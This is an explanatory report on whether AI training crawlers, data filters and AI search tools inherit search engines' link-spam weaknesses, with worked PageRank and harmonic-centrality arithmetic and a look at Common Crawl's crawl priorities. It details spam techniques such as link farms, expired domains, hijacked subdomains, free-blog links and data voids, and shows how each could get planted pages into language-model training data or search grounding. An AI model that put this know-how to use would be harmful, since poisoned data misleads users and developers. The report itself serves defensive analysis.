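# Do AI crawlers and AI search tools inherit the link-authority weaknesses of search engines?

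## How links became a measure of trust, and how spam networks exploit it

Link-based authority is a score of trust or importance that a search engine computes for a web page or a whole site from the links that lead to it. Search engines adopted such scores in the late 1990s because the words on a page are a poor guide to whether anyone should believe it, even when they make its topic clear, and a link from an unrelated author looked like independent evidence. High rankings bring visitors and therefore money, so an industry grew up to manufacture links, and search companies have been trying to discount these links ever since.

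Companies now use crawlers (programs that download pages automatically) to gather text from the web for training language models, and chatbots search the web while they answer questions. In both cases, a person, a formula or a model has to choose which of many billions of pages to use. If that choice depends partly on a link score, manufacturing links might manipulate AI systems as well as search engines.

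### The link graph and PageRank

The link graph records which pages link to which others. It can also record links between hosts (whole sites under one name, such as www.example.org), where one host links to another if any of its pages links to any page on the other. A crawler collects the graph as a by-product because it finds new pages by following links.

The best-known score on this graph is PageRank, which Larry Page, Sergey Brin and two Stanford colleagues described in 1998. It counts the links coming in to a page, each weighted by the score of the page it comes from. In the version that Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005), in *Link Spam Alliances*, use, the score of page i is

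p(i) = c × [sum of p(j)/out(j) over all pages j that link to i] + (1 − c)/N

Here out(j) is the number of links on page j, N is the number of pages on the web, and c is the damping factor, usually 0.85. The formula models a surfer who follows a random link on the current page with probability c and otherwise jumps to a random page on the web. A page's PageRank is the share of time the surfer spends on it. If every page has at least one outgoing link, the scores add up to 1, so the average score is 1/N.

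The definition is circular because each page's score depends on the scores of other pages. In practice, one starts with equal scores and applies the formula repeatedly until the order of the pages settles, which takes about 20 rounds.

Spammers can exploit the last term, which gives every page (1 − c)/N simply for existing, even a page created this morning only to carry a link. The amount per page is tiny, but a spammer can create many pages at little cost.

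### What a link farm gains

A link farm is a set of pages made to link to a target page to raise its link-based score. In a simple example, a spammer controls one target and k other pages, which Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina call boosting pages. Each boosting page links only to the target, and the target links back to all k of them. No outside page links to any of these pages. The target's score is p₀, and each boosting page's score is b.

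The target divides what it passes on among k links, so

b = c·p₀/k + (1 − c)/N

Each boosting page passes on c times its whole score to the target, and there are k of them, so

p₀ = c·k·b + (1 − c)/N

Putting the expression for b into the equation for p₀ gives p₀ = c²·p₀ + (1 − c)(ck + 1)/N, and therefore

p₀ = (1 − c)(ck + 1) / (N(1 − c²))

Since 1 − c² is (1 − c)(1 + c), this simplifies to (ck + 1)/((1 + c)N). With c = 0.85 and k = 1,000, the target's score is 851/(1.85N), or about 460 times the average page's 1/N. A page with no incoming links scores 0.15/N, so the target's score is about 3,000 times as high.

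The target page's score grows linearly with k. Each extra boosting page adds roughly 0.46/N, and the thousandth adds as much as the first, so the only limits are the spammer's time and budget for domain names and hosting. The farm's 1,001 pages hold a total score of 1,001/N, which is exactly their fair share, but the way they are linked concentrates 46% of it on the target page.

The links back to the boosting pages raise the target's own score. Without them, the score that reaches the target would go no further, and the target would score about 128/N. With them, some of that score returns to the target through the boosting pages, which multiplies the target's score by 1/(1 − c²), or 3.6. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina prove that the same pages can't give the target a higher score than they do when every boosting page links only to the target and the target links only to boosting pages (one is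 enough).

Spammers can score higher still by cooperating. Suppose two of them each own a farm of 1,000 boosting pages. They remove the links from their target pages back to the boosting pages and have the two targets link to each other instead. By the paper's formula, each target now scores 851/N, nearly double what either had alone, because the boosting pages no longer receive any of the targets' score.

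Links from pages that the spammer doesn't control raise the target's score by a further cλ/(1 − c²), where λ is the total score coming in through those links. If λ is just 1/N, the target's score rises as much as it would from 1/(1 − c), or 6.7, extra boosting pages. A page with 1,000 times the average score and 50 links on it passes 20/N through each link, so one link from that page raises the target's score as much as about 133 extra boosting pages would.

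A spammer can therefore raise a target page's ranking in two ways, by making more pages or by getting links from pages that already have authority. Search researchers developed a countermeasure that works well against making more pages but much less well against getting those links.

### Measuring distance from trusted seeds

*Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) proposed a version of PageRank that gives a starting score only to trusted "seed" sites, rather than to every page. People choose the seeds by inspecting a small set of sites and marking the good ones. Trust then passes from the seeds along links. It is multiplied by the factor c at each step and split when a page links to several others. A page gets very little trust if it is far from any seed or can be reached only through pages with hundreds of links.

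The method relies on approximate isolation, the observation that good pages seldom link to bad ones. Bad pages often link to good ones, but they gain no trust by doing so.

The link farm's boosting pages then start from zero, so their number, k, drops out of the target's score. The score becomes cλ/(1 − c²), where λ is now the trust that arrives from outside the farm. Without that trust, the target scores zero however many boosting pages the farm has.

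Gyöngyi and colleagues tried this on the full August 2003 index of AltaVista, a large search engine of the time, which covered 31 million sites. To find seeds, they ranked sites by how much of the web one could reach by following links from them. Many of the top-ranked sites were spam, partly because spammers had been copying an entire public web directory, including its thousands of good links. The researchers discarded sites that no major directory listed, inspected 1,250 of the rest by hand, and kept 178, each with an identifiable institution or company behind it.

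They then compared the two scores on a sample of 748 hand-classified sites, 135 of them spam. They sorted the web by PageRank and cut the list into 20 buckets, each holding 5% of the total score. Spam made up almost 20% of the sampled sites in the second-highest PageRank bucket and about half in the ninth and tenth. The top five TrustRank buckets had virtually no spam. The exact figures are uncertain because each percentage comes from at most 50 sites and the paper's first author did the classifying, but the gap between the two methods is too wide for these limits to explain.

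TrustRank can't distinguish honest sites from spam when no other sites link to them. More than 13 million of the sites, over a third, had no incoming links, so they all got a trust score of zero. TrustRank's inventors considered this harmless because such sites rank low anyway.

They also knew how spammers would get trust from outside their own sites. One way was to post links on an unmoderated message board that good sites link to. Another was to build a honey pot, a set of useful pages (such as copies of Unix manuals) that attracts genuine links and carries hidden links to spam.

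### Buying and borrowing a reputation

Much of the modern link trade is an attempt to increase λ. Google's spam policies define link spam as creating links to or from a site mainly to manipulate rankings. Examples include paid links, excessive link exchanges, links in widgets and footers, and forum comments with keyword-stuffed signatures.

The cheapest links on the market are on sites that other people own. In the late 2010s, $6 bought 26 links from fake user profiles, some of them on .edu and .gov sites. The price comes from *Purchased Fame* (Van Goethem, Miramirkhani and colleagues, 2019), for which the researchers bought twelve link services, at up to $86 each, to see what they would receive.

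Most of the more expensive services placed their links on private blog networks, which are sets of sites that look like ordinary blogs but exist to link to paying customers. Each customer's link appears in a post of several hundred words on a related topic, so that both the page and the link look natural. These networks improve on ordinary link farms because their operators prefer domains that already have incoming links from unrelated sites. Van Goethem and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise such blogs and found 3,552 of them among the 52,777 websites they scanned. The largest groups under a single owner contained several hundred sites.

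Those pre-linked domains are usually expired names. When an owner stops paying for a domain, anyone can register it, and other sites' links still point to it. A veteran of the trade described the method to Gizmodo as "taking the power of its links" and said it was 15 or 16 years old. One example in Google's policies is casino content on a former elementary school site. In link-graph terms, the buyer inherits the previous owner's λ without having to earn the trust.

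A spammer without a domain can also publish on a host that already ranks well. One way is to hijack a forgotten subdomain whose address still points to a cloud server the organisation no longer has. An attacker who claims that server controls what appears under the organisation's name. *Cloudy with a Chance of Cyberattacks* (2024) reports manipulative search optimisation in 75% of the web pages collected from such hijacked subdomains. Some attackers had linked the hijacked pages to one another in both directions, as allied link farms do.

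A legal way to use another site's reputation is to pay for space on it. A finance company, for example, buys space on a newspaper's site for its loan reviews, which then rank far better than they would on a site of their own. This works because Google "generally applies a presumption" that a page, even a new one, matches the overall quality of its domain. Host reputation, the standing a page gains from the site that publishes it, is therefore a deliberate feature of the ranking. Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) introduced rules against abusing host reputation, abusing expired domains and mass-producing content. Enforcement now depends on where the searcher is. Google can manually penalise the rented pages outside the European Economic Area, but inside it Google may instead rank that part of the site independently of the rest.

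Van Goethem and colleagues pointed their twelve purchases at twelve of their own sites, which were expired domains they had revived with the old content and left alone for at least four months. On Google, even the expensive packages brought no apparent improvement, and two of those sites dropped. Results on Bing were mostly the same, but four sites went from outside the top 50 to first place for a query, one of them with a $6 package. As the researchers acknowledge, twelve sites are too few to give a success rate. The results do suggest that resistance to bought links varies by search engine, and that a system drawing on a different index could fare quite differently.

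Rankings with no spam defence are even easier to manipulate. Majestic, a company that ranks websites by their incoming links, ignored the quality of those links in 2018. *Tranco* (2018), a paper on lists of top websites, describes how its authors moved a domain up Majestic's list by buying links. The links vanished after the authors stopped paying, but the domain kept its position for more than two months because Majestic keeps counting a link for at least 120 days. The authors also found a way to create links for free. Some websites print part of the address a visitor requests as a link on the page, so anyone can create a link from such a site by writing the right address.

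### What PageRank does at Google now

Google stopped showing PageRank scores to the public years ago, and outsiders long had to guess whether the score still counted. The US government's antitrust case over Google's search business produced better evidence. In early 2025, two senior engineers answered questions from James Allan, an expert in the case, and notes of the calls became court exhibits.

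In the U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), Nayak said that PageRank, one of Google's original signals, is still a factor in how Google measures page quality. In the department's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), Hyung-Jin Kim, who started Google's page-quality team about 17 years before the call, described PageRank as "a single signal relating to distance from a known good source" that feeds the quality score.

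That is much closer to TrustRank than to the 1998 PageRank formula. It also fits a Google patent, *Producing a ranking for pages using distances in a web-link graph* (2018), which describes the simple PageRank equation as vulnerable to manipulation and scores a page by its distance from seed pages. The method uses the shortest distance from a seed other than the nearest one, perhaps the second- or third-nearest, so a stray link from a single seed doesn't help much. The patent doesn't prove that Google uses this method, but Kim's phrase describes it much better than it describes the original PageRank.

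Links also help Google judge whether a page fits a query. Kim named three fundamental signals for this: anchors (links from other pages), body (the words on the page) and clicks (how long users stay before they return to the results). Quality is a separate score, which he called "hugely important even today". He said that it is largely fixed and applies mostly to the site, whatever the query. A site-level score like this makes a page on a reputable host worth paying for.

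Both engineers recalled when link counting failed. Nayak said that an early signal judged a page partly by how many others linked to it, and that advertisers responded with huge sites full of useless text. Kim remembered these content farms paying students 50 cents an article. Google had to build new signals in response, and Nayak put the total at over 100 raw signals by 2025.

The exhibits are good evidence that Google still used link distance in assessing quality in early 2025. They don't show how much it counted, because they give no weights and many of the details are redacted. They also describe the search system at a time when, according to Nayak, Google was rethinking it from the ground up around language models.

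### Data voids

All of these scores help to choose between pages that match a query, but they help much less when hardly any pages match. A data void is a query for which few reliable pages exist, so planted pages face little competition. Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft coined the term in 2018.

*Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) gives the example of Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of about 500 people. Searches for the name brought up mostly pages that weather and property services generate automatically for every town in the country. Anyone who wrote a few pages about the place and did a little search optimisation could reach the first page of results.

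Voids also open suddenly. Almost nobody searched for Sutherland Springs, another small Texas town, until a gunman attacked a church there in November 2017. Within hours, people on Twitter and Reddit were pushing posts that tied the town and the killer to "Antifa", knowing that search engines had little else to show. Newsweek then ran an article attributing the claim to far-right media. The results page cut the headline short, so searchers saw a trusted publication apparently stating that Antifa was responsible. The manipulators got a reputable site to carry their message without paying for it or hacking the site.

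Others create their own void by coining or adopting a phrase that only their pages use, and then urge people to search for it.

In *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025) tried to count results pages of doubtful quality. They ran 1.4 million queries that people had shared on social media through Google three times between October 2023 and September 2024. Google showed a warning when it doubted the quality of the results. The warning appeared for 301 queries in the first round and none in the last, though the average quality of the results had barely changed. The researchers trained a model on Google's warnings and used it to find similar pages without one. It flagged between 0.44% and 1.16% of all the pages, 29 to 58 times as many as Google had marked. A simple cutoff on the average quality of the sites shown gave a similar range, 0.63%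 to 0.83%. Because the queries all came from social media posts, the share among ordinary searches could well be lower.

TrustRank can't separate good sites from spam among the third of sites that have no incoming links. Its inventors could disregard this because better-linked sites would outrank them. In a data void, though, there may be no better-linked site on the subject. Every candidate then has a trust score near zero, so a spammer doesn't need a link farm to compete.

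### Where an AI system could pick up a link score

A page goes through several stages before an AI system repeats its content, and each stage may or may not use a link score.

No crawler can download everything, so its operator needs a rule for what to fetch first and how much to take from each host. If the text is for training, developers then keep only what looks useful, and the text they keep can shape what a model learns.

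An AI search service retrieves web pages and writes an answer that cites them. It sends a query to a search index, which is a stored and ranked collection of pages, and gets back a short list. A model then chooses which pages on the list to read. A browsing agent makes this choice repeatedly as it searches, opens pages and follows links over several steps. Giving the model these pages to base its answer on is called grounding. The model cites only some of the pages it has read.

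An AI system can inherit the weakness of link-based scores directly or indirectly. It does so directly when it computes or reads such a score itself. For example, a crawler would inherit the weakness directly if it fetched hosts in order of harmonic centrality, a score that is high when many hosts can reach a given host in few link steps. Anyone who could inflate a host's score could then make the crawler fetch that host earlier.

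With indirect inheritance, the AI system relies on an index, a label or a trained model that links have shaped, without receiving a link score itself. Google's Gemini app may be an example. It can ground its answers with a product called FastSearch, which Nayak offered in his call as a demonstration of RankEmbed, a model that matches queries to pages by meaning. Google trained RankEmbed on a month of its own search data, and links had helped to decide which pages appeared in those searches. Testing would have to show whether enough of the links' influence survives the training for a link farm to exploit.

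To exploit indirect inheritance, a spammer first has to get past the search engine and any spam filters its operator maintains. Where the inheritance is direct, the AI developer has to supply the defence. The Majestic experiment gives a fair picture of a link score without such a defence.

When a model favours a reputable site, it can be hard to tell whether links are the cause. A model might prefer a famous newspaper because an index ranked it highly, or because the newspaper's name often appeared in favourable contexts in the training text. Links may have had little to do with the second kind of preference, but spammers can exploit either kind by getting a page published on the newspaper's site.

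A stage may also use no link signal. Link farms then have no effect on it, but it also loses the protection that TrustRank gave, and a page with no inbound links competes on its text alone.

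## How training crawlers decide which pages to fetch

A crawler always knows of more pages than it can download. Common Crawl, a small American nonprofit, has archived parts of the web since 2008 and lets anyone use the copies. It fetches about 3 billion pages in a typical monthly crawl. Those pages contain more than 500 billion links to over 25 billion different addresses, according to *Common Crawl*, a set of lecture slides by the nonprofit's engineer Nagel (2023). Common Crawl uses a link score to help choose which of these addresses to fetch.

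That choice affects many AI models. *How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data* (Burns, 2026) cites a Mozilla Foundation study in which 64% of 47 language models were trained on at least one filtered version of Common Crawl's archive. *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024), which draws on interviews with Common Crawl's director and main crawl engineer, reports that more than 80% of the training text for GPT-3, the model family behind the first ChatGPT, came from the archive. Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI also have their own crawlers, but almost all the other developers who describe their training data use Common Crawl.

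### The crawl loop

A basic crawler starts from a list of seed addresses. It downloads those pages, extracts their links, and adds every new address to a queue. It gives each queued address a priority, downloads the highest-priority pages, extracts their links, and repeats until it has enough pages.

The priority rule mostly determines which pages a crawler fetches. Without one, a single site could fill the queue, because a sitemap, a file where a site lists its own pages for crawlers, can point to as many as 2.5 billion addresses. Crawlers also have to avoid overloading the servers they visit. Common Crawl waits at least five seconds between requests to the same host, which allows at most about 240,000 pages per host in a two-week crawl, so anyone who wants more than that in the archive needs more hosts.

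Common Crawl's loop is slightly different because it draws up its list before each crawl begins. According to Nagel in early 2023, about 4 billion candidate addresses came from links in the preceding crawl and another 4 billion from sitemaps. A further 1.5 billion came from a one-day exploratory crawl that started at the home pages of 40 million hosts and domains. (A domain is a registered name, such as example.org, which can contain many hosts.) Common Crawl merged these into a database of 25 billion addresses and picked 4 billion to fetch, of which about 3 billion downloaded successfully.

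Common Crawl used PageRank to set its crawler's priorities until 2012. For the next few years it relied mostly on lists of web addresses from other companies, chiefly the search engine blekko, which donated its rankings. Since 2017 it has used harmonic centrality.

### Harmonic centrality

The harmonic centrality of a host x is

H(x) = the sum of 1/d(y,x) over all other hosts y

where d(y,x) is the smallest number of link steps that lead from y to x. A host that links directly to x adds 1, a host two steps away adds 1/2, and a host three steps away adds 1/3. A host with no path to x adds nothing.

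Common Crawl's *Web Graph Statistics Gets a Proper Upgrade* (2026) defines the measure by how reachable a host is from all the others. Burns reverses this, describing it as how many domains a site can reach. Such a score would be worthless against spam, since any site can reach many domains by linking to Wikipedia.

In a graph of 100 million hosts, a new host x has no inbound links, so H(x) = 0. A spammer then sets up 1,000 farm hosts that link to x, and no outside host links to the farm. Each farm host is one step from x and adds 1 to H(x). No other host can reach x, so H(x) rises to 1,000.

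Now suppose that x has no farm but gets one link from a central host, which half the graph can reach in two steps. Those 50 million hosts are now three steps from x and add 1/3 each:

50,000,000 × 1/3 ≈ 17 million

The rest of the graph may add more, but a spammer would already need about 17 million farm hosts to match that one link. Under PageRank, by contrast, a farm of 1,000 pages lifted its target to about 460 times the average score without links from outside the farm.

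The same arithmetic makes a link from a central host worth more to a spammer than it would be under PageRank or TrustRank, which divide the score a page passes on among all its links. Harmonic centrality involves no such division, so if the central host links to 1,000 spam hosts, each gains the full 17 million. Even a single link can raise the scores of the whole farm. If the central host links to one spam host, and that one links to the other 999, half the graph can reach each of the 999 in four steps, which adds 12.5 million to each one's score.

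A second link from a central page adds almost nothing if the same half of the graph reaches that page in two steps, because x is still three steps away. The spammer needs only one good link, which might come from an expired domain.

Links from free blogs may be a cheaper way to raise a site's priority in Common Crawl, which schedules its crawl by the ranks of whole domains. In its 2021 domain graph, the free blogging services wordpress.com and blogspot.com ranked 18th and 24th. The graph treats each service as one domain, though each has more than 5 million subdomains. A link from anyone's free blog would therefore seem to count as a link from one of the most central domains on the web, provided the crawler had fetched the page containing it.

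Burns, who works at Common Crawl and in search optimisation at the software company Intuit, gives website owners much the same advice. He writes that a single link from a site deep in the web's core could raise a domain's harmonic centrality more than dozens of links from isolated sites.

### What a high rank buys

Common Crawl uses a domain's rank to limit how many addresses it will take from that domain. In 2022 the limits followed a logarithmic scale, from 35 million addresses for top domains down to 1,000 for domains that ranked below 64 million or that the crawler had never seen. The crawler then uses page-level link measures to choose among a domain's pages.

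Baack reports that, besides rank, Common Crawl considers whether an address is new or hasn't been visited for a while, and raises the priority of both kinds. The minimum score for inclusion varies with a monthly quota. Common Crawl's director defended the quota on grounds of quality, arguing that a crawl ten times as big would go further down the rankings and bring in more junk. Despite the priority given to new addresses, about half of those in each monthly crawl have appeared in an earlier one, partly because the same top domains always score high.

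A higher rank therefore gets a spammer more pages in the archive and more frequent crawler visits. Burns suggests that this leads to greater representation in training data. Having more distinct pages archived plausibly has that effect, but it is less clear that repeat visits do, because developers commonly remove duplicate text before training.

The lower limit is useful to spammers because Common Crawl's budget allows every domain up to 1,000 addresses, much as PageRank gives every page a minimum score. A spammer with 1,000 cheap domains could have as many as a million pages eligible for the crawl without a single central link. The real number would probably be much lower, because the crawler still has to discover the domains and their pages have to compete for the quota. But a farm spread across enough domains can still get a lot of text into the archive, even if it gains almost nothing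 in centrality.

### Is it less influenced by spam?

Common Crawl has said from the start that ranking by harmonic centrality gives results "with less influence from spam". Nagel (2017) made this claim in *Common Crawl's First In-House Web Graph*, but the post contains no measurement to support it. He repeated it in his 2023 slides, citing a 2013 talk by the computer scientist Paolo Boldi. Baack also repeats it in his paper, relying on a statement from the crawl engineer.

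The worked example supports the claim only for isolated link farms. The slides also give both rankings for 26 leading .edu domains, all of which rank higher by harmonic centrality than by PageRank. Stanford, for example, is 78th by harmonic centrality and 337th by PageRank. This could be because manipulated sites rank above the universities in PageRank, but it could equally be because universities have links from many different parts of the web. A proper test would count the spam at each level of both rankings, as Gyöngyi and colleagues did for TrustRank.

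Spam still got through after the switch. In October 2017 the crawler ran into a cluster of linked spam sites and downloaded 56 million pages from 70,000 domains, or 1.5% of that month's crawl. Those pages linked to a network of 320,000 domains with 2.5 billion subdomains. The crawler downloaded an average of 800 pages per domain, so the cluster got in by having many domains that each contributed fairly few pages. The slides don't include the domains' ranks at the time.

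Common Crawl responded by limiting how many subdomains it visits per domain and by blocking the worst clusters. To find them, it looks for domains with a poor centrality rank and too many subdomains or outgoing links. One version of the rule multiplies the rank by the number of subdomains. In the 2021 graph, 6suqmv2.site had the highest product, with a rank of about 34 million and nearly a million subdomains. Blogspot.com had five times as many subdomains, but it ranked 24th, so its product was about 270,000 times smaller. Once staff identify a few members of a cluster, they can find others by looking for groups of domains that all link to one another, directly or indirectly.

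This is a sensible use of centrality, and it catches farms that the measure already scores low. A farm with one central link would rank better, so its product would be smaller and the rule would be less likely to flag it.

Common Crawl's staff also watch the crawl and step in when it gets stuck among what the director called "junk pages trying to sell you blenders and stuff". They aim to keep spam from taking over a crawl but accept that some will remain. Common Crawl leaves most judgements about content to the people who use the data.

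Common Crawl also helps spammers by publishing its rankings with every release of the graph, which Google doesn't do. A consultant, Metehan Yesilyurt, has built a free tool that uses them to show how the ranks of about 18 million domains have changed, so anyone who buys a link can check whether it worked. The rankings lag, however. In 2023, Common Crawl was computing them from three monthly crawls and using them to guide the next three.

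Reputable sites are also opting out of Common Crawl. The New York Times and a growing number of other rights holders now block its crawler through robots.txt, the file that specifies what crawlers may fetch. Spammers who want to be in the training data have no reason to do this, so on subjects those sites cover, planted pages will face less competition in the archive than on the open web.

### Choosing pages by their text

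A crawler can instead rank pages by how useful their text would be for training. *CRAW4LLM* (Yu, Liu and Xiong, 2025) simulated this on a stored copy of 900 million English pages and their links, taken from a commercial search engine's index.

The crawler starts from 10,000 random pages. It follows their links, scores each newly found page with a text classifier that developers use to filter training data, and adds the page to a queue. The 10,000 best pages in the queue go into the training set, and their links supply the next candidates. The cycle repeats until the set contains 20 million pages.

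For comparison, one crawler prioritized the pages with the most incoming links and another chose pages at random. These crawlers collected 20 million pages in one version of the test. In another, they collected 40 million and the classifier kept the better half. Yu and colleagues then trained a model with 411 million parameters on each set of 20 million pages and tested it on 23 standard tasks, where a score of 0 means random guessing.

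| How the crawler chose pages | Pages crawled | Average score | Share of best possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most incoming links | 20 million | 0.1556 | 69.5% |
| Most incoming links | 40 million | 0.1865 | 83.3% |
| At random | 20 million | 0.1748 | 78.1% |
| At random | 40 million | 0.1964 | 87.7% |
| Text quality | 20 million | 0.2133 | 95.3% |

The "best possible" model was trained on pages that the same classifier rated in the top 10% of the whole collection, and it scored 0.2239.

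Surprisingly, choosing pages by their number of incoming links did worse than choosing at random. Yu and colleagues found only a poor correlation between a page's incoming links and its classifier score, which helps explain why link counts didn't improve on random selection, but not why they did worse.

Yu and colleagues report that their quality-guided crawler needs only 21% as many pages as the link-based one to reach the same performance. The link-based crawler never reached that performance, even with 80 million pages. They extrapolated that it would need 96 million, compared with 20 million for their own crawler. Their crawler also has to download a page before it can score it, and counting every page it looked at raises the figure to 48%.

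These results come from a simulation with a very small model, and they are weaker evidence about Common Crawl than they seem. The link-based crawler counted links to individual pages, whereas Common Crawl ranks domains by harmonic centrality. More importantly, the pages came from a search engine's main index, so the search engine could already have removed spam. The experiment therefore did little to test a link score's main intended purpose in a crawler, which is to keep spam out.

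A crawler like this would ignore the number of links a farm could produce, but links would still matter because it can only find pages that other pages link to, and it follows links from its highest-rated pages first. Yu and colleagues found that highly rated pages tend to link to other highly rated pages. A spammer would want one link from a well-written page and some text that the classifier rates highly, and language models have made such text much easier to produce.

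### Google's corpus and its search crawler

The best evidence on Gemini, Google's family of models, comes from the antitrust case. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) found that Google pretrains Gemini on a dataset called the Google Common Corpus. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a mass of general text. The corpus includes large amounts of web text from a repository called Docjoins. An internal document describes the main part of Docjoins as public documents "visited at least once by Googlebot in the last few months". Googlebot is Google's search crawler. The opinion redacts the number of documents, but according to the same internal document, Common Crawl, with its 3 billion documents, is much smaller.

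According to the opinion, signals of a page's quality and popularity, along with a spam score, help Google decide how often to crawl it. The quality signal draws on PageRank. Two exhibits suggest that the popularity signal depends partly on the number of links to the page and on visits recorded by the Chrome browser.

Together, these findings mean that Gemini's training data can indirectly inherit the influence of links. Links raise a page's quality score, a higher score can bring Googlebot back more often, and a page must have been visited recently to be in the repository. The training team then receives the pages that Googlebot has gathered.

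This route may not matter much in practice. A page needs only one visit in the last few months to qualify, and Googlebot visits an enormous number of pages. Links would mainly help obscure pages that Googlebot might otherwise skip for months, though a spammer's pages are likely to start out obscure. The opinion doesn't explain how Google selects pages from Docjoins for the corpus, so it's unclear how much of the links' influence remains after that selection. A spammer using this route would at least have to deal with Google's spam score, a defence that has had far more investment than Common Crawl's.

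### What the other labs disclose

OpenAI's GPTBot collects pages that may go into training, OAI-SearchBot collects pages for ChatGPT's search features, and ChatGPT-User fetches pages when a user's request calls for it. If a site allows both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, OpenAI may crawl it once and use the results for both purposes. A rule that prioritizes pages for search could therefore also affect the training data. OpenAI doesn't explain in its documentation how either crawler chooses pages, so we can't tell from it whether links play a part.

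Anthropic similarly uses ClaudeBot for training, Claude-SearchBot for search, and Claude-User for users' requests. On October 30, 2026, it began to recognise a new machine-readable signal that lets site owners refuse AI training. Anthropic also does not disclose how its crawlers set priorities. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* credits the company with disclosing its crawler's name and opt-out procedure, but not its public datasets or data-processing methods. Anthropic called the list of datasets proprietary.

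Since August 2, 2026, the EU has been able to enforce a rule that developers of general-purpose models publish a summary of their training data. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, developers use the official template to identify their crawlers, explain each one's purpose and behaviour, and say when it collected the data. They also have to summarise the top 10% of domains by amount of content supplied. A list of domains would let outsiders check whether heavily linked sites are over-represented.

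They can't do that yet for the big labs. The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin assessed the summaries available when enforcement began and reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that no provider had named the specific websites it crawls. Some, including Mistral, hadn't identified their crawlers. Most said they used Common Crawl but not which release. If they had named the release, anyone could search Common Crawl's public index for a known spam network and see which of its pages were in the raw data.

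By early December, AIAL had found 80 summaries and listed 46 models that still lacked one. Its tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, gives a D+ for usefulness to every OpenAI and Anthropic summary it has graded. The small developer Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative got A+.

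## How crawled pages are filtered for training, and what planted pages can do

A page in a crawl archive still has to get past the developer's filters. According to Yu and colleagues, developers often discard more than 90% of what a crawler collects. They remove duplicates, pages in other languages and obvious junk, and many then keep only the best of the rest. To decide which pages are best, they need examples of good ones, and the developers of some of the first large language models used links to find those examples.

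### From links to a learned judgement

OpenAI trained GPT-2, its 2019 language model, on WebText, a collection of millions of web pages. Radford, Wu and colleagues introduced WebText in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. They wanted pages that people had vetted, but hiring people to sort the whole web would have cost too much. So they took the pages that Reddit users had linked to, if the link had at least 3 karma (roughly, votes for it minus votes against). They treated karma as a sign that other users found a link "interesting, educational, or just funny" (quoted in service-science.info's *Annotated Bibliography Item*).

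This was a very simple link score. A single link was enough, and every vote counted the same, whoever cast it. A spammer who had known about the rule could have put a page into the training set with one post and a few accounts to vote for it.

OpenAI never released WebText, so researchers study an open replica called OpenWebText. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) found that 1% of OpenWebText's 311,000 domains supplied 75% of its documents. The BBC and the Guardian were the largest sources, at 1.5% each, followed by the Washington Post and the New York Times.

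For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to tell good examples from random Common Crawl pages. The good examples were Wikipedia articles, books, and linked pages like those in WebText. The classifier learned which words and short phrases were more common in the good examples, and could then score any web page by how closely it resembled them.

Links helped choose the training examples, but the finished classifier scores a page only on its words, so a page that nobody links to can score as well as one that thousands of people have shared.

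Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this classifier from OpenAI's description to find out what it had learned. Their copy distinguished the good examples from random pages about 92% of the time. But its scores for about 17,600 news articles showed no significant difference between outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable and those they rate as unreliable.

The topic of a text mattered much more. The researchers also scored 12,100 essays from an English-language exam. Essays on whether advertisements exaggerate the quality of products scored 67 percentage points higher than essays on the baseline question. Essays with high and low marks from the examiners differed by only about 8 points. Among opinion pieces in school newspapers, writing about Donald Trump and the presidential election added 35 points compared with writing about food, and doubling the length added 9.

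An upvote on Reddit is at least weak evidence that someone thought a page was worth reading. The classifier seems to have learned the subjects and style that went with upvotes, but little of the judgement behind them. A spammer could satisfy it with a long, impersonal, newspaper-style article, even if the article were false.

For LLaMA, released in 2023, Meta trained a classifier to recognise pages that resemble those Wikipedia cites as references. A spammer doesn't need to get a page cited on Wikipedia, which is harder than posting it on Reddit because any Wikipedia editor can remove a bad reference. The classifier only checks whether the page resembles those that are cited. *AboutMe* (2024) tested classifiers trained on pages linked from Reddit or Wikipedia and reports that they gave high scores to news and media websites.

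More recent filters have less to do with links. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a public test bed for comparing filters, using 240 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from Common Crawl. Its best classifier took its good examples from a collection of instructions with answers and from popular answers on a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. Votes still matter, since the best answer in a thread needed a score of at least 5, but Reddit users were now voting on the text itself. Yu and colleagues used this classifier to guide their simulated crawler.

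Li and colleagues trained classifiers on different sets of good examples, then trained a model with 6.9 billion parameters on the top 10% of pages that each classifier picked. On a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect, their own examples led to a score of 41.0, a mix like GPT-3's to 37.5, and Wikipedia alone to 35.7. Pages linked from Reddit led to the lowest score, 34.7. Developers therefore have a good reason, unrelated to spam, to drop link-based labels.

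### Link scores as a filter

A developer could also filter pages directly by link score, using the scores that Common Crawl publishes. Li and colleagues sorted pages into fifths by their host's PageRank in Common Crawl's graph. They then trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on 28.8 billion tokens each.

The model trained on the top fifth of pages by PageRank scored 26.1. Models trained on the other fifths, in descending order of PageRank, scored 27.3, 26.6, 26.3 and 27.1. A model trained on a random sample of all the pages scored 27.8, higher than any of these, and one trained on pages chosen by the text classifier scored 30.2.

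Every fifth did worse than the random sample, more likely because each was too narrow than because PageRank favors less useful pages. In that case, the bottom fifth should have beaten the random sample. The differences are small, though, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't sufficiently explore how much scores vary between training runs. They had also removed much of the spam with simple rules beforehand, so the test shows that PageRank doesn't find more useful text among fairly clean pages, but not whether it would help keep spam out.

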